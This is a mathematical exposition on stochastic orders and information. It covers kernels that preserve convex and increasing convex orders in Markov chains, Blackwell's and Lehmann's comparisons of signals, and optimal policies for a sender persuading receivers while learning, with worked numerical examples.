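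Conversely, a mean-preserving kernel that preserves domination must be Blackwell-preserving. If λ and μ have equal mass and mean, domination between them is the Blackwell order. The kernel leaves both masses and means unchanged, so the same is true of their images. The kernel in the doctor example is not Blackwell-preserving, so it doesn't preserve domination either.

The argument works only if there is a lowest outcome. On the whole real line, consider the kernel that multiplies x by 3 or by −1 with equal probability. It is mean-preserving, and it preserves the convex order because (σf)(x) = ½f(3x) + ½f(−x) is convex whenever f is. But it doesn't preserve the increasing convex order. A certain outcome of 0 dominates a certain outcome of −1 before the step. The step leaves 0 unchanged and sends −1 to −3 or 1, so the increasing convex function max(x, 0) then has an expectation of 0 starting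 from 0 and 1/2 starting from −1.

Reversing the scale gives the matching result for second-order dominance. If u is increasing and concave, then σu is concave, and its maximum is at 1 because the kernel also leaves that point in place. So σu is increasing, and every Blackwell-preserving kernel on [0, 1] preserves second-order dominance between probability distributions.

### Markov chains and the increasing convex order

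Researchers who study queues and computer systems ask the same question about Markov chains that needn't preserve the mean. Ben Mamoun, Bušić and colleagues, in *Increasing Convex Monotone Markov Chains*, give an exact criterion for chains on the states 1, …, n. Let Pᵢₖ be the probability of moving from i to k. For each j from 2 to n, compute

fᵢⱼ = Σ (k − j + 1) Pᵢₖ, summed over k = j, …, n.

The chain preserves the increasing convex order exactly when, for every such j, fᵢⱼ is increasing and convex in i.

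This is the general check applied to call functions, since fᵢⱼ is the average of max(k − (j − 1), 0) after one step from i. To prove that the criterion is necessary, Ben Mamoun and colleagues compare a start at i first with a start at i + 1, and then with an even chance of starting at i − 1 or i + 1, which is a two-point test between neighbouring states. For a mean-preserving chain only convexity needs checking, because a chain that starts in state 1 stays there and f₁ⱼ is 0. The formula assumes evenly spaced states. On an uneven grid, convexity means that the slopes between neighbouring points never fall, as in the table for {0, 0.4, 0.5, 1}.

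The criterion compares probability distributions, but any kernel that satisfies it also preserves domination between measures of different total mass, because averaging against such a kernel keeps increasing convex functions increasing and convex, and keeps non-negative functions non-negative.

Without mean preservation, a chain can preserve either first-order dominance or the increasing convex order without preserving the other. Ben Mamoun and colleagues give two chains on three states:

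| Start | First chain: probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Second chain: probabilities of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |

The first chain preserves first-order dominance but not the increasing convex order, because its probability of reaching state 3 rises by 0.3 and then by only 0.1 as the starting state increases, which isn't convex. The second chain preserves the increasing convex order but not first-order dominance, because its probability of reaching at least state 2 goes from 0.8 to 0.7 and back to 0.8.

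An older matrix condition for the increasing convex order is necessary and sufficient when the states are all the integers. Ben Mamoun and colleagues show that it is sufficient but not necessary when there are finitely many states. In that case it also requires the chain to stay in the first or last state once it gets there, so most queues don't satisfy it. Mean-preserving chains always meet this requirement, and for them the older condition agrees with the new one.

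If a chain fails the criterion, we can still bound it from above by one that passes, but there may be no lowest such bound. For the first chain, the probabilities of reaching state 3 become convex if we raise either the last from 0.5 to 0.7 or the first from 0.1 to 0.3, and no passing chain lies below both of the resulting bounds. In a five-state example, the long-run mean of the original chain is 3.32. Two bounds based on the increasing convex order give 3.51 and 3.57, and one based on first-order dominance gives 3.67. In other numerical experiments, the increasing convex bounds were not always closer.

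Preservation also makes it possible to compare when two chains reach the top state. If one chain stays above another in the increasing convex order at every date, it is at least as likely to be in the top state at each date. If neither chain leaves the top state, the higher chain tends to reach it sooner, in the first-order sense. The walk on {0, 0.4, 0.5, 1} has reached 1 after one, two and three steps with probabilities 0.167, 0.167 and 0.278 if it starts at 0.5, and 0, 0.133 and 0.133 if it starts at 0.4.

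### When the two kernels differ

So far both measures have passed through the same kernel. Suppose instead that λ passes through σ′ and μ through σ, and that σ(x) is above σ′(x) for every x. Then σ∘λ is above σ′∘λ. If σ also preserves the order, σ∘μ is above σ∘λ, and therefore above σ′∘λ. The same conclusion holds if σ′ preserves the order instead, or if some kernel between the two does.

*Convex order and preservation of convexity for Bayesian posterior updates* (Bayraktar and Wang, 2026) proves both parts of this argument for a problem in which the kernel changes over time. Someone observes data that depend on an unknown number, for example the mean of a normal distribution or the rate of a Poisson process. They keep track of one summary, such as their current estimate of the number or the probability that it exceeds some threshold. If the number has only two possible values, the probability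 of one of them describes everything the person believes. With more possible values, the same summary can come from strong or weak evidence, so the kernel also depends on the number of observations.

For a broad family of data distributions, and under mild technical conditions, Bayraktar and Wang prove two results:

- Of two people with the same current summary, the one who has made fewer observations faces the more spread-out distribution after the same number of further observations.
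- The expected value of a convex function of the future summary is a convex function of the current one.

The first result orders the kernels and settles a conjecture by Ekström and Wang. The second shows that each kernel preserves the convex order.

Suppose the unknown mean has a standard normal prior and each observation adds independent normal noise with variance 1. After n observations, the next one changes the estimate by a normal amount with mean 0 and variance 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so the first three changes have variances 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. Each change is independent of the current estimate, so each update preserves the convex order.

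Both results matter when someone must decide repeatedly whether to stop or pay for another observation. The usual method works backwards from the last date. The first result applies at each step only if the value of continuing is still a convex function of the summary, or a concave one when the aim is to minimise a cost.

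## Comparing sources of information

A signal, which statisticians call an experiment, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. To compare two signals with the convex order, we first turn each into a distribution of posterior beliefs. If one signal is better than the other, a Blackwell-preserving kernel keeps it better.

### From signals to posteriors

Let π be the prior probability that a product is good. An observation s has probability p₁(s) if the product is good and w(s) overall, so by Bayes' rule the posterior probability that the product is good is πp₁(s)/w(s). Multiplying each posterior by w(s) and adding up over all observations gives π, so the mean of the posteriors equals the prior.

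Conversely, every distribution of posteriors with mean π comes from some signal. An observation produces posterior x with weight w if it occurs with probability wx/π when the product is good and w(1 − x)/(1 − π) when it is bad. These probabilities add up to 1 in each state because the posteriors have mean π.

With a prior of 1/2, three tests of the product give the following posteriors:

| Test | Chance of a pass if good | Chance of a pass if bad | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail |
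|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (accuracy 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75, with probability 0.5 | 0.25, with probability 0.5 |
| Strong (accuracy 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9, with probability 0.5 | 0.1, with probability 0.5 |
| Screening | 1 | 0.6 | 0.625, with probability 0.8 | 0, with probability 0.2 |

A decision maker who sees only the posterior can attain the same expected losses as one who sees the signal itself. Blackwell (1951) shows this in *Comparison of Experiments* by replacing each signal with a "standard experiment", whose observation is the posterior at a uniform prior.

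### Why the best payoff is convex

Suppose an action has payoff a₁ if the product is good and a₀ if it is bad. At posterior x, its expected payoff is a₀ + (a₁ − a₀)x, which is a straight line in x. The best achievable payoff v(x) is the highest of these lines at x, and a maximum of straight lines is convex.

*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves that v is convex by comparing choices at different posteriors. Let m be a weighted average of two posteriors y and z. The action that is best at m is also available at y and z, and its payoff at m is the same weighted average of its payoffs at y and z. Choosing separately at y and z does at least as well, so v(m) is at most the weighted average of v(y) and v(z).

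The expected payoff from a signal is the average of v over its posteriors. Every convex function on finitely many posteriors is the maximum of finitely many lines, and each line corresponds to an action. So one signal is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when its distribution of posteriors is higher in the convex order. Blackwell credits this result to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, who had communicated it privately.

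The ranking of two signals doesn't depend on the prior, as long as both states are possible. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, computes all posteriors at a uniform prior and multiplies the payoffs in each state by the ratio of the actual prior to the uniform one. Changing the prior therefore has the same effect as changing the payoffs, and the comparison already covers all payoffs.

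### Blackwell's theorem for two states

Let P and Q be two signals about the same two states, with the same prior. The following are equivalent:

1. In every decision problem, the best expected payoff with P is at least as high as with Q.
2. A mean-preserving kernel turns Q's posteriors into P's.
3. Adding noise to P's observations reproduces Q, where the noise may depend on the observation but not on the state.

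Economists call the noisy signal in condition 3 a garbling of P.

To get from condition 3 to condition 2, let M(j, k) be the probability that the noise turns observation j of P into observation k of Q. Let αⱼ and βₖ be the overall probabilities of these observations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that P's observation was j, given that the noisy one is k, is

t(k, j) = αⱼM(j, k)/βₖ.

Someone who knows j learns nothing more about the product from k, because the noise doesn't depend on the state. The posterior after k is therefore the average of the posteriors after each j, with weights t(k, j). These weights form a mean-preserving kernel from Q's posteriors to P's.

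The same formula also converts a mean-preserving kernel t into noise, M(j, k) = βₖt(k, j)/αⱼ. If the product is good, P gives observation j with probability αⱼxⱼ/π, where xⱼ is the posterior after j. After the noise, observation k has probability (βₖ/π) Σⱼ t(k, j)xⱼ. The sum is Q's posterior after k because the kernel preserves the mean, so the whole expression is the probability that Q gives k when the product is good. The calculation for a bad product is the same.

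Condition 2 implies condition 1 by Jensen's inequality. The converse uses bets whose best payoff is max(x − t, 0). If P is at least as good as Q for all of these bets, then P's call function is at least as high as Q's everywhere. Since the means are equal, the test for the convex order gives the kernel in condition 2.

Blackwell's own proof constructs this kernel from tangent lines. For each signal, the area under the distribution function of the posteriors up to y is a convex function of y, and P's curve is nowhere below Q's. A tangent to P's curve at a point where that curve lies strictly above Q's cuts Q's curve at two points, a and b. Moving all of Q's weight between a and b to those two points, without changing the mean, raises Q's curve to the tangent on that interval. P's curve is still at least as high, because a convex curve never passes below its tangents. Repeating this at a dense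 sequence of points brings Q's curve up to P's. The successive posteriors form a bounded martingale, which converges, and its limit gives a single kernel.

In 1951 Blackwell could prove only for two states that condition 1 implies condition 3. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) reports that Sherman and Stein had since proved it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof without that restriction. For two states, he also describes the comparison in terms of two errors, approving bad products and rejecting good ones. P is above Q when, for every decision rule based on Q, there is a rule based on P that approves the same share of bad products and rejects no larger share of good ones.

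With more than two states, posteriors no longer lie on a line, so the tangent construction isn't available. Börgers instead uses a zero-sum game. One player chooses noise to add to P. The other chooses a table of losses, one for each observation of Q and each state, and tries to make the expected loss from the noisy version of P exceed the expected loss from Q. If P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem, then for each table some noise keeps P's expected loss no higher than Q's. Because the game has an equilibrium, one choice of noise does this for every table. If the noisy signal gave some observation more often than Q does in some state, a table with a loss only for that observation and state would make its expected loss higher than Q's. So the noisy signal must have the same probabilities as Q.

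### Two tests that are ranked

For signals with two possible observations, Blackwell gives a simple rule: P is above Q exactly when P's lowest posterior is at most Q's and its highest is at least Q's. The strong test is therefore above the weak one. The mean-preserving kernel from the weak test's posteriors to the strong test's is:

| From | Share to 0.1 | Share to 0.9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13/16 | 3/16 | 0.25 |
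| 0.75 | 3/16 | 13/16 | 0.75 |

In the other direction, reversing the strong test's result with probability 3/16 reproduces the weak test, since 0.9 × 13/16 + 0.1 × 3/16 = 0.75.

Suppose someone can decline to bet on the product or accept a bet that wins $100 if it is good and loses $100 if it is bad. Without a test, the bet has an expected gain of zero. With the weak test, the person bets after a pass for an expected gain of $50, so the test is worth $25 on average. With the strong test, the expected gain after a pass is $80, so the test is worth $40 on average. If the possible loss is $400 instead, a posterior of 0.75 is too low to justify betting, so the weak test is worth nothing, while the strong test is worth $25.

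Finding the noise is harder when the better signal has a continuous range of posteriors. *Constructive Blackwell's Theorem*, by Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, gives a formula that applies when the inequality between the integrated distribution functions is strict inside the range. The noisy observation is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and h(x), where x is the better signal's posterior and h is an increasing function computed from the two distributions. For example, suppose x is uniform on [0, 1] and the noisier signal's posterior should be 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. Then h is 1/4 for x up to 1/3, and 1 above that. A draw of at most 1/4 leads to a posterior of 1/3, and a higher draw leads to 2/3.

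### Two tests that are not ranked

The screening test never fails a good product, so a fail proves that the product is bad. Its lowest posterior, 0, is below the weak test's 0.25, but its highest, 0.625, is below the weak test's 0.75. By Blackwell's rule, neither test is above the other. Two bets that each win $100 if the product is good show the disagreement:

| Loss if the product is bad | Posterior needed to bet | Value with the weak test | Value with the screening test |
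|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.2 | $37.50 | $42.50 |
| $200 | 0.667 | $12.50 | $0 |

With $25 at risk, the person bets even if the product fails the weak test, so that test never changes the decision and has no value. The screening test helps because it identifies some products to avoid. With $200 at risk, the person needs stronger evidence that the product is good than a pass on the screening test provides. The weak test is better when the possible loss exceeds about $71.

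Even the strong test does not rank above the screening test. If the loss is $5, the strong test never changes the decision, so the bet is worth $47.50 with the strong test and $48.50 with the screening test.

A single-number measure of information would rank every pair, but different measures rank this pair differently. The posteriors of the weak and screening tests have the same variance, 0.0625, so someone whose penalty is the squared error of a probability forecast is indifferent between them. The screening test ranks higher by entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, because it reduces entropy by 0.24 bits on average, against 0.19 for the weak test. Both measures respect Blackwell's order. Cheng and Kim (2024) note in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* that a measure that averages a function of the posterior respects Blackwell's order exactly when that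 function is convex.

### Why the preferred direction reverses

A mean-preserving spread of money hurts a risk-averse person because their utility is concave in money and they have no action to choose after seeing the outcome. With a spread of posteriors, they learn the posterior before they act and can choose a different action at each one, so their best expected payoff is convex in the posterior.

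This is true for risk-averse people too, because the payoffs a₁ and a₀ can be utilities. Suppose someone has $400 and utility √wealth, and can win or lose $100 on the product. Their expected utility is 20 with no test, about 20.55 with the weak test and about 20.93 with the strong one. The best expected utility is convex in the posterior even though utility is concave in wealth.

Someone who ranks posteriors by the portfolio version of second-order dominance therefore picks the worse signal, even choosing a worthless test over a perfect one. Other terms can mislead in the same way. In *Constructive Blackwell's Theorem*, the less spread-out distribution "majorizes" the other, so the less informative signal majorizes the more informative one. A reader can check which convention an author uses by seeing how it ranks a perfect test against a worthless one.

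Arieli and colleagues give a test for the Blackwell order that uses increasing concave functions, but it is correct only when the priors, which are the means of the posteriors, are equal. Otherwise a posterior that is always 0.4 would count as more informative than one that is always 0.5, although neither provides any information.

### Domination as a class of decision problems

Domination also compares payoffs across a class of decision problems, although Arieli and colleagues don't describe it that way. The class follows from the integral test, under which μ dominates λ exactly when every non-negative increasing convex function has at least as large an integral under μ as under λ.

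In some decision problems, one option pays 0 in both states and every other action pays at least as much in the good state as in the bad one. Each action's expected payoff is then a line that never slopes down as the posterior probability of the good state rises. The maximum of these lines and 0 is non-negative, increasing and convex. Conversely, any non-negative increasing convex function on finitely many posteriors is the maximum of finitely many such lines. Each line is the expected payoff of an allowed action, and including the option that pays 0 doesn't change the maximum because the function is already non-negative. So μ dominates λ exactly when the total payoff from μ is at least as high as that from λ in every such problem.

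The receivers in Arieli and colleagues' model face such a problem. Declining the product gives a payoff of 0. Adopting it gives 1 if it is good and −l/(1 − l) if it is bad, where l is the lowest posterior at which a receiver will adopt. At posterior x, the expected payoff from adopting is (x − l)/(1 − l), so the receiver can obtain max(x − l, 0)/(1 − l). Comparing call functions therefore amounts to comparing these receivers' expected payoffs for every l.

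If the two measures have equal masses and means, the restriction on actions makes no difference, and domination reduces to the Blackwell order. We can bring any decision problem into the class by adding one constant to every action's payoff in the good state and another to every action's payoff in the bad state. These additions change the total payoff from both measures by the same amount, so they don't affect the comparison.

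The Blackwell order cannot rank two products with different priors, because someone whose only action pays 1 in the good state prefers the higher prior, while someone whose only action pays 1 in the bad state prefers the lower one. Domination excludes the second person, so it can rank a product with prior 0.6 and a weak test above one with prior 0.5 and no test. But a higher prior doesn't always compensate for less information. A product with prior 0.6 and no test doesn't dominate one with prior 0.5 and a weak test, because a bet that risks $200 to win $100 has value only for the second product.

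When masses differ, the option to decline, which is worth 0, ensures that extra people can't lower the total. The company in the earlier example has 200 customers at 0.4 and 200 at 0.6, and its rival has 400 at 0.2, 300 at 0.5 and 100 at 1. Suppose approaching a customer costs 0.4, and each one the product suits brings in 1. If the companies choose whom to approach, the first expects a profit of 40 and the second 90. If they had to approach everyone, the first would expect 40 and the second 10, so domination doesn't imply a higher total in problems without the option to decline.

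### The complaint that too few signals are ranked

With three or more states, Blackwell's order may not rank two signals even when one looks clearly better. Suppose demand is low, medium or high. A sharp forecast predicts "up" with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 in these states, and a vague one does so with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Blackwell showed in 1951 that a two-outcome signal ranks below the sharp forecast only if its middle probability is the average of the outer two. The vague forecast's middle probability is 0.5 but the average is 0.55, so the two forecasts are unranked.

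The vague forecast is better for a bet that demand won't be medium. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and the bet wins $30 if demand is low or high and loses $60 if it is medium. The expected payoff is 0 after either result of the sharp forecast. It is positive after an "up" result from the vague forecast, and the vague forecast is worth $1 on average.

Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argues that requiring one signal to be better in all decision problems is too strong. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, recall Lehmann's example of signals that show the state plus uniform noise. Suppose one scale overstates a weight by an amount uniform between 0 and 1, and another by an amount uniform between 0 and 1.5. To turn the first scale's reading into the second's, we would have to add an independent error between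 0 and 0.5. The total error would then be between 0.5 and 1 with probability 1/2, but the second scale's error is in that range with probability 1/3. So no independent error works, although the first scale seems plainly better. If the second scale's error went up to 2, adding 0 or 1 with equal probability would work.

### Lehmann's reply

Lehmann restricts the comparison to monotone decision problems, in which states and actions are ordered and the best action is higher in higher states. In the original version, each state has an ideal action and payoffs fall as the action moves away from it. Later authors allow any problem with single-crossing payoffs, meaning that if a higher action is better than a lower one in some state, it is also better in every higher state. The bet that demand won't be medium is not monotone, because betting is right when demand is low, wrong when it is medium and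 right again when it is high.

The signals must also satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that higher observations are relatively more likely in higher states. Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, shows that for such signals Lehmann's order has a description by noise. Unlike Blackwell's noise, this noise may depend on the state, but it must be at least as likely to produce high observations in a lower state as in a higher one. Such noise weakens the link between high states and high observations. It turns the sharp forecast into the vague one:

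| Demand | Chance that "up" stays "up" | Chance that "down" becomes "up" | Resulting chance of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The sharp forecast is therefore at least as good in every monotone problem. The scales are also ranked, because if the true weight is θ and the better scale reads x, then 1.5x − 0.5θ has the same distribution as the worse scale's reading and, for a given x, falls as θ rises.

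The restriction doesn't help us compare the weak and screening tests because, as Cheng and Kim point out, Lehmann's order and Blackwell's coincide when there are only two states. Once we drop the actions that are never useful, one of any two remaining actions is better in the good state and the other is better in the bad state, so every two-state problem is monotone.

The main gain is in economic problems that already have this structure. Cheng and Kim list uses in auctions, finance, screening and grantmaking. Kim extends the comparison to actions with several dimensions, such as a seller's menu of quantities and prices. Like Blackwell's order, Lehmann's doesn't depend on the prior, so people with different priors can agree on the ranking.

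### What the restriction gives up

Whether a signal satisfies the likelihood ratio condition depends on how we order the states. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a firm whose profits are highest under a centrist parliament, lower under a right-wing one and lowest under a left-wing one. A political poll that separates left from right satisfies the condition when the centre is in the middle, but not when the states are ordered by the firm's profits. They prove, for three states, that if the better signal has two outcomes and fails the condition, the other signal must be a garbling of it, even if we consider only monotone problems. The other signal need not be a garbling if the better one satisfies the condition.

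Lehmann's order also works less well when someone can choose a source after learning which problem they face. A person with access to both the weak and the screening test can use the screening test for the $25 risk and the weak one for the $200 risk. This is at least as good as letting a coin choose the test. Wang proves a converse for unrestricted problems: if choosing from a set of sources is at least as good as having a given signal in every problem, then some lottery over the set, with fixed odds and a known result, is above that signal in Blackwell's order. The converse fails for monotone problems. In a four-state example, at least one of two sources is as good as a third signal in each monotone problem, but no fixed lottery over the two is at least as good in all of them. The converse holds again if the person must use one source for several monotone problems at once, provided that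 all the sources in a set rank their observations compatibly.

Yang and Yang show that under Bayes' rule, no order strictly weaker than Blackwell's can be described both by the values of decision problems and by kernels on posteriors. A decision problem with only one action has a linear value function, so the class of value functions must contain every linear function. A kernel description also requires the class to be closed under maxima, and maxima of linear functions approximate every convex function, which brings back Blackwell's order. Kim's noise doesn't contradict this, because it acts on observations and depends on the true state. Domination has both descriptions because its class leaves out decreasing linear functions, but its upward kernel does not represent learning by Bayes' rule.

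In *Weighted Garbling*, Kim and Obara (2024) keep every decision problem but require only that one signal provide at least a fixed fraction of the other's value of information, meaning the gain over acting on the prior alone. Suppose a rare test reveals the product's quality one time in ten and otherwise leaves the posterior at 1/2. Blackwell's order doesn't rank it against the weak test. For the bet that risks $100 to win $100, the rare test is worth $5 and the weak one $25. That is the lowest ratio in any decision problem, so the rare test always provides at least a fifth of the weak test's value. The weak test guarantees no fraction of the rare test's value, because for a bet that risks $400 to win $100, the rare test is still worth $5 and the weak test is worth nothing.

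## Persuading a receiver while still learning

Blackwell's order compares signals for a person who both sees the signal and makes the decision. Arieli and colleagues introduced domination for situations in which a sender sees the signals and wants other people to adopt a product, whatever its quality. In their motivating example, from the COVID-19 pandemic, a government wants people to get vaccinated early even if the vaccine is only moderately effective, but people agree only if they think it is probably highly effective. The government receives trial results gradually and has to decide how much to share.

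### The model

The product is good with prior probability π and otherwise bad. In each period the sender privately sees a new signal and updates her posterior, and one new receiver arrives. The receiver knows everything the sender has announced so far and adopts the product only if their own posterior is at least l, where l > π. Before she learns anything, the sender commits to a rule for what to announce in every situation.

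Since receivers only choose whether to adopt, the sender needs only two announcements, "adopt" and "don't adopt". Once a receiver has adopted, the sender stops giving out information. Later receivers then have the same posterior as the first adopter, so they adopt too. So the sender only has to decide when to first recommend adopting. If she does so in period t, her payoff is wₜ, which never rises with t. A sender who discounts the future by a factor δ per period has wₜ = δᵗ⁻¹.

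A receiver who hears "adopt" knows the rule the sender follows but not her posterior. The receiver's own posterior is the average of hers over all the situations in which she would say "adopt". She can therefore say it in some situations where her posterior is below l, provided that her posterior is far enough above l in the others where she says it.

Let μₜ be the distribution of the sender's posterior in period t, counting only the cases in which she hasn't yet recommended adoption. Its mass is the probability of those cases. She chooses a sub-measure νₜ of μₜ, with mean at least l, for which she recommends adoption now. The rest passes through the kernel σₜ that describes her next signal:

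μₜ₊₁ = σₜ∘(μₜ − νₜ).

Her expected payoff is the sum of wₜ|νₜ| over all periods. In an optimal policy, every nonzero νₜ has mean exactly l, because a higher mean would let her recommend adoption more often.

The analysis depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the sender commits to her rule. If she could change it later, she would always recommend adoption, and nobody would listen. Arieli and colleagues cite work by Best and Quigley and by Mathevet and colleagues in which a sender who faces many receivers in turn keeps to such a rule to protect her reputation. The second assumption is that the sender learns at the same rate whatever she announces and however many people adopt. This is doubtful for vaccines, since every vaccination produces data, and Arieli and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect this effect.

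### The greedy policy and its value

The greedy policy persuades as many people as possible in the current period and ignores the future. It takes all the weight of μₜ above some cutoff y, and enough of the weight at y that the portion taken, νₜ, has mean l.

Finding this portion is a linear program. Let s(x) be the share of the weight at x for which the sender recommends adoption. She maximises ∫ s dμ subject to 0 ≤ s(x) ≤ 1 and ∫ s(x)(x − l) dμ(x) ≥ 0. For any number c ≥ 0 and any s that meets these constraints,

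∫ s dμ ≤ ∫ s(x)[1 + c(x − l)] dμ(x) ≤ ∫ max(1 + c(x − l), 0) dμ(x).

The first step adds c times an amount that isn't negative. The second replaces s(x) with 1 where the bracket is positive and with 0 where it is negative. So every c gives an upper bound on adoption. If the greedy cutoff is y < l, choosing c = 1/(l − y) turns the bracket into (x − y)/(l − y), which is positive above y and negative below it. Both steps are then equalities for the greedy policy. If the whole of μ has mean at least l, the sender can persuade everyone, and c = 0 gives the right value. Writing g(μ) for the most adoption possible now, we get

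g(μ) = min over c ≥ 0 of ∫ max(1 + c(x − l), 0) dμ(x).

(If μ has no weight above l, the minimum may be a limit that no c reaches.)

For example, suppose the posterior is uniform on [0, 1] and l = 3/4. The integral is 1 for c = 0, 0.5625 for c = 2, 0.5 for c = 4 and 0.5625 for c = 8. It is smallest at c = 4, so the cutoff is y = 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. This is correct because the top half of the uniform distribution has mean 3/4.

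The number c converts excess over the threshold into additional adoptions. Each unit of weight at a posterior of 1 exceeds the threshold by 1/4, which is enough to bring in one unit of weight from the cutoff, 1/4 below the threshold. Each unit of weight at 1 therefore yields two adoptions, in agreement with the formula 1 + 4(1 − 3/4) = 2.

With y = l − 1/c, the integral equals C_μ(y)/(l − y), so the call function determines the greedy value. Risk analysts use the same formula for losses. *Buffered probability of exceedance* (Mafusalov and Uryasev, 2018) studies the share of losses, counted from the largest down, whose average equals a given threshold. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives both forms of the minimum and notes that the best y is the quantile at which those largest losses begin.

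The function max(1 + c(x − l), 0) is non-negative, increasing and convex in x. If μ dominates λ, the function's integral is at least as large under μ as under λ for every c, so its minimum over c is too, and g(μ) ≥ g(λ). For example, if customers buy only when their posterior is at least 0.55, the company from before with 200 customers at each of 0.4 and 0.6 can persuade 267 of them. Its rival, with 400 at 0.2, 300 at 0.5 and 100 at 1, can persuade 486.

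Conversely, if μ allows at least as much greedy adoption as λ at every threshold l from 0 to 1, then no top portion of λ has a higher mean than the top portion of μ with the same mass, so μ dominates λ.

### What waiting gains and costs

Waiting never reduces total adoption. Instead of persuading the weight ν now, the sender could follow the same weight through all her later signals and recommend adoption in the last period. The weight's mean would still be l, because the kernels preserve the mean. With a finite horizon, a sender who doesn't mind delay can therefore stay silent until the end, and the information she gains may let her persuade more people in total.

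Arieli and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two periods. The prior is 1/2 and the threshold l is 0.72. The first signal is correct with probability 3/4 and the second, conditionally independent of the first, with probability 4/5. After the first signal, the posterior is 0.25 or 0.75, each with probability 1/2. The greedy policy takes all the weight at 0.75 and a little of the weight at 0.25, for a total of 25/47. The remaining weight is all at 0.25, and the second signal can raise that posterior only to 4/7, which is below l, so nobody adopts in period 2.

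If the sender stays silent in period 1, the second signal raises some of the mass at 0.75 to 12/13. This mass is far enough above l to be pooled with all the mass at 4/7 and some at 3/7. She then persuades a total mass of 0.637, but one period later.

There is also a compromise. With w₁ = 1, three policies can be optimal:

| Policy in period 1 | Adoption in period 1 | Adoption in period 2 | Optimal when w₂ is |
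|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.532 | 0 | at most 0.691 |
| Partial | 0.331 | 0.291 | between 0.691 and 0.955 |
| Silent | 0 | 0.637 | at least 0.955 |

Each cutoff is the reciprocal of the number of later adoptions lost for each adoption now. This number is about 1.05 for the first 0.331 of adoption, which gives the upper cutoff of about 0.955. After that, the weight at 12/13 no longer brings in all the weight at 4/7, and the number rises to about 1.45, which gives the lower cutoff. Arieli and colleagues print 0.618 for the lower cutoff and 25/58, or about 0.431, for the partial policy, as in their 2024 version. With their parameters, the correct values are 65/94 ≈ 0.691 and 125/378 ≈ 0.331.

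The greedy policy is optimal for every w₂ up to 1 if the second signal is either worthless or perfect, so a better second signal does not always favour waiting. A worthless signal gives no reason to wait. With a perfect signal, the sender ends with weight only at 0 and 1, and the mass she can persuade is the weight at 1 divided by l. Persuading a mass α now uses up lα of the weight that would have reached 1. This reduces the mass she can persuade later by exactly α, so waiting only adds delay.

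In another of their examples, the best policy changes several times as the second signal becomes more informative. The first posterior is uniform on [0, 1], l is 3/4 and w₂ is 24/25. The second signal reveals the quality with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing. The greedy policy is optimal if q is below about 0.09 or above about 0.84. Silence is optimal if q is between about 0.12 and 0.51, and a partial policy is optimal in the two gaps between these ranges.

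### Interval policies

Suppose the sender decides to persuade a mass β now, less than the greedy amount. With many possible posteriors, she can choose this mass in many ways. An interval policy takes all the weight strictly between two cutoffs on either side of l, and possibly some of the weight at the cutoffs, so that the mean is l. For each β up to the greedy amount, there is exactly one such policy. With the uniform distribution, l = 3/4 and β = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.85. At β = 1/2, the interval runs from 1/2 to 1, which is the greedy policy.

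In terms of domination, the interval policy removes the shadow of a weight β placed at l. The shadow is the least spread-out choice, so removing it leaves the most spread-out remainder. The sender keeps the posteriors far from l, including the high ones that can later bring in other weight.

A better remaining measure today is useful only if it stays better after the next signal, so Arieli and colleagues need Blackwell-preserving kernels. They prove that if every kernel σₜ is Blackwell-preserving, some interval policy is optimal. The proof starts from any policy ν′ₜ, with remaining measures μ′ₜ, and builds an interval policy that persuades the same mass in every period. Suppose that μₜ, the remaining measure under the interval policy, is above μ′ₜ in the Blackwell order. This holds in period 1, when the two are equal.

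1. Some mean-preserving kernel κ turns μ′ₜ into μₜ. It turns ν′ₜ into a part ψ of μₜ with the same mass and mean, and turns the remainder μ′ₜ − ν′ₜ into μₜ − ψ. So μₜ − ψ is above μ′ₜ − ν′ₜ.
2. Let νₜ be the interval policy for that mass. Since νₜ is at most as spread out as ψ, its remainder μₜ − νₜ is above μₜ − ψ.
3. The kernel σₜ preserves the Blackwell order, so μₜ₊₁ is above μ′ₜ₊₁, and the argument repeats.

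Both policies persuade the same mass in every period, so they have the same payoff. The sender then has to choose only one number per period, the mass to persuade, instead of a whole measure. The theorem doesn't determine these numbers, which depend on the payoffs wₜ and the signals still to come.

The conclusion can fail for other kernels. Arieli and colleagues give an example with l = 2/3, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3/4. The first posterior is 1/3, 1/2 or 3/4, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. In the next period the sender learns the truth if her posterior is 1/2 and learns nothing otherwise, as in the doctor example.

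Any interval policy takes weight from 1/2 and 3/4, the points on either side of l. The best one is greedy: it persuades all the weight at both points and earns 6/7. But the sender will learn more only about the weight at 1/2, so it is worth saving. If she instead combines the weight at 3/4 with the weight at 1/3, the mean is again 2/3, and she persuades 5/7 now. The weight at 1/2 then splits equally between 0 and 1, which lets her persuade another 3/14. Her payoff is 5/7 + (3/4)(3/14) = 7/8, which exceeds the best interval policy's 6/7.

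### Random walks and an impatient sender

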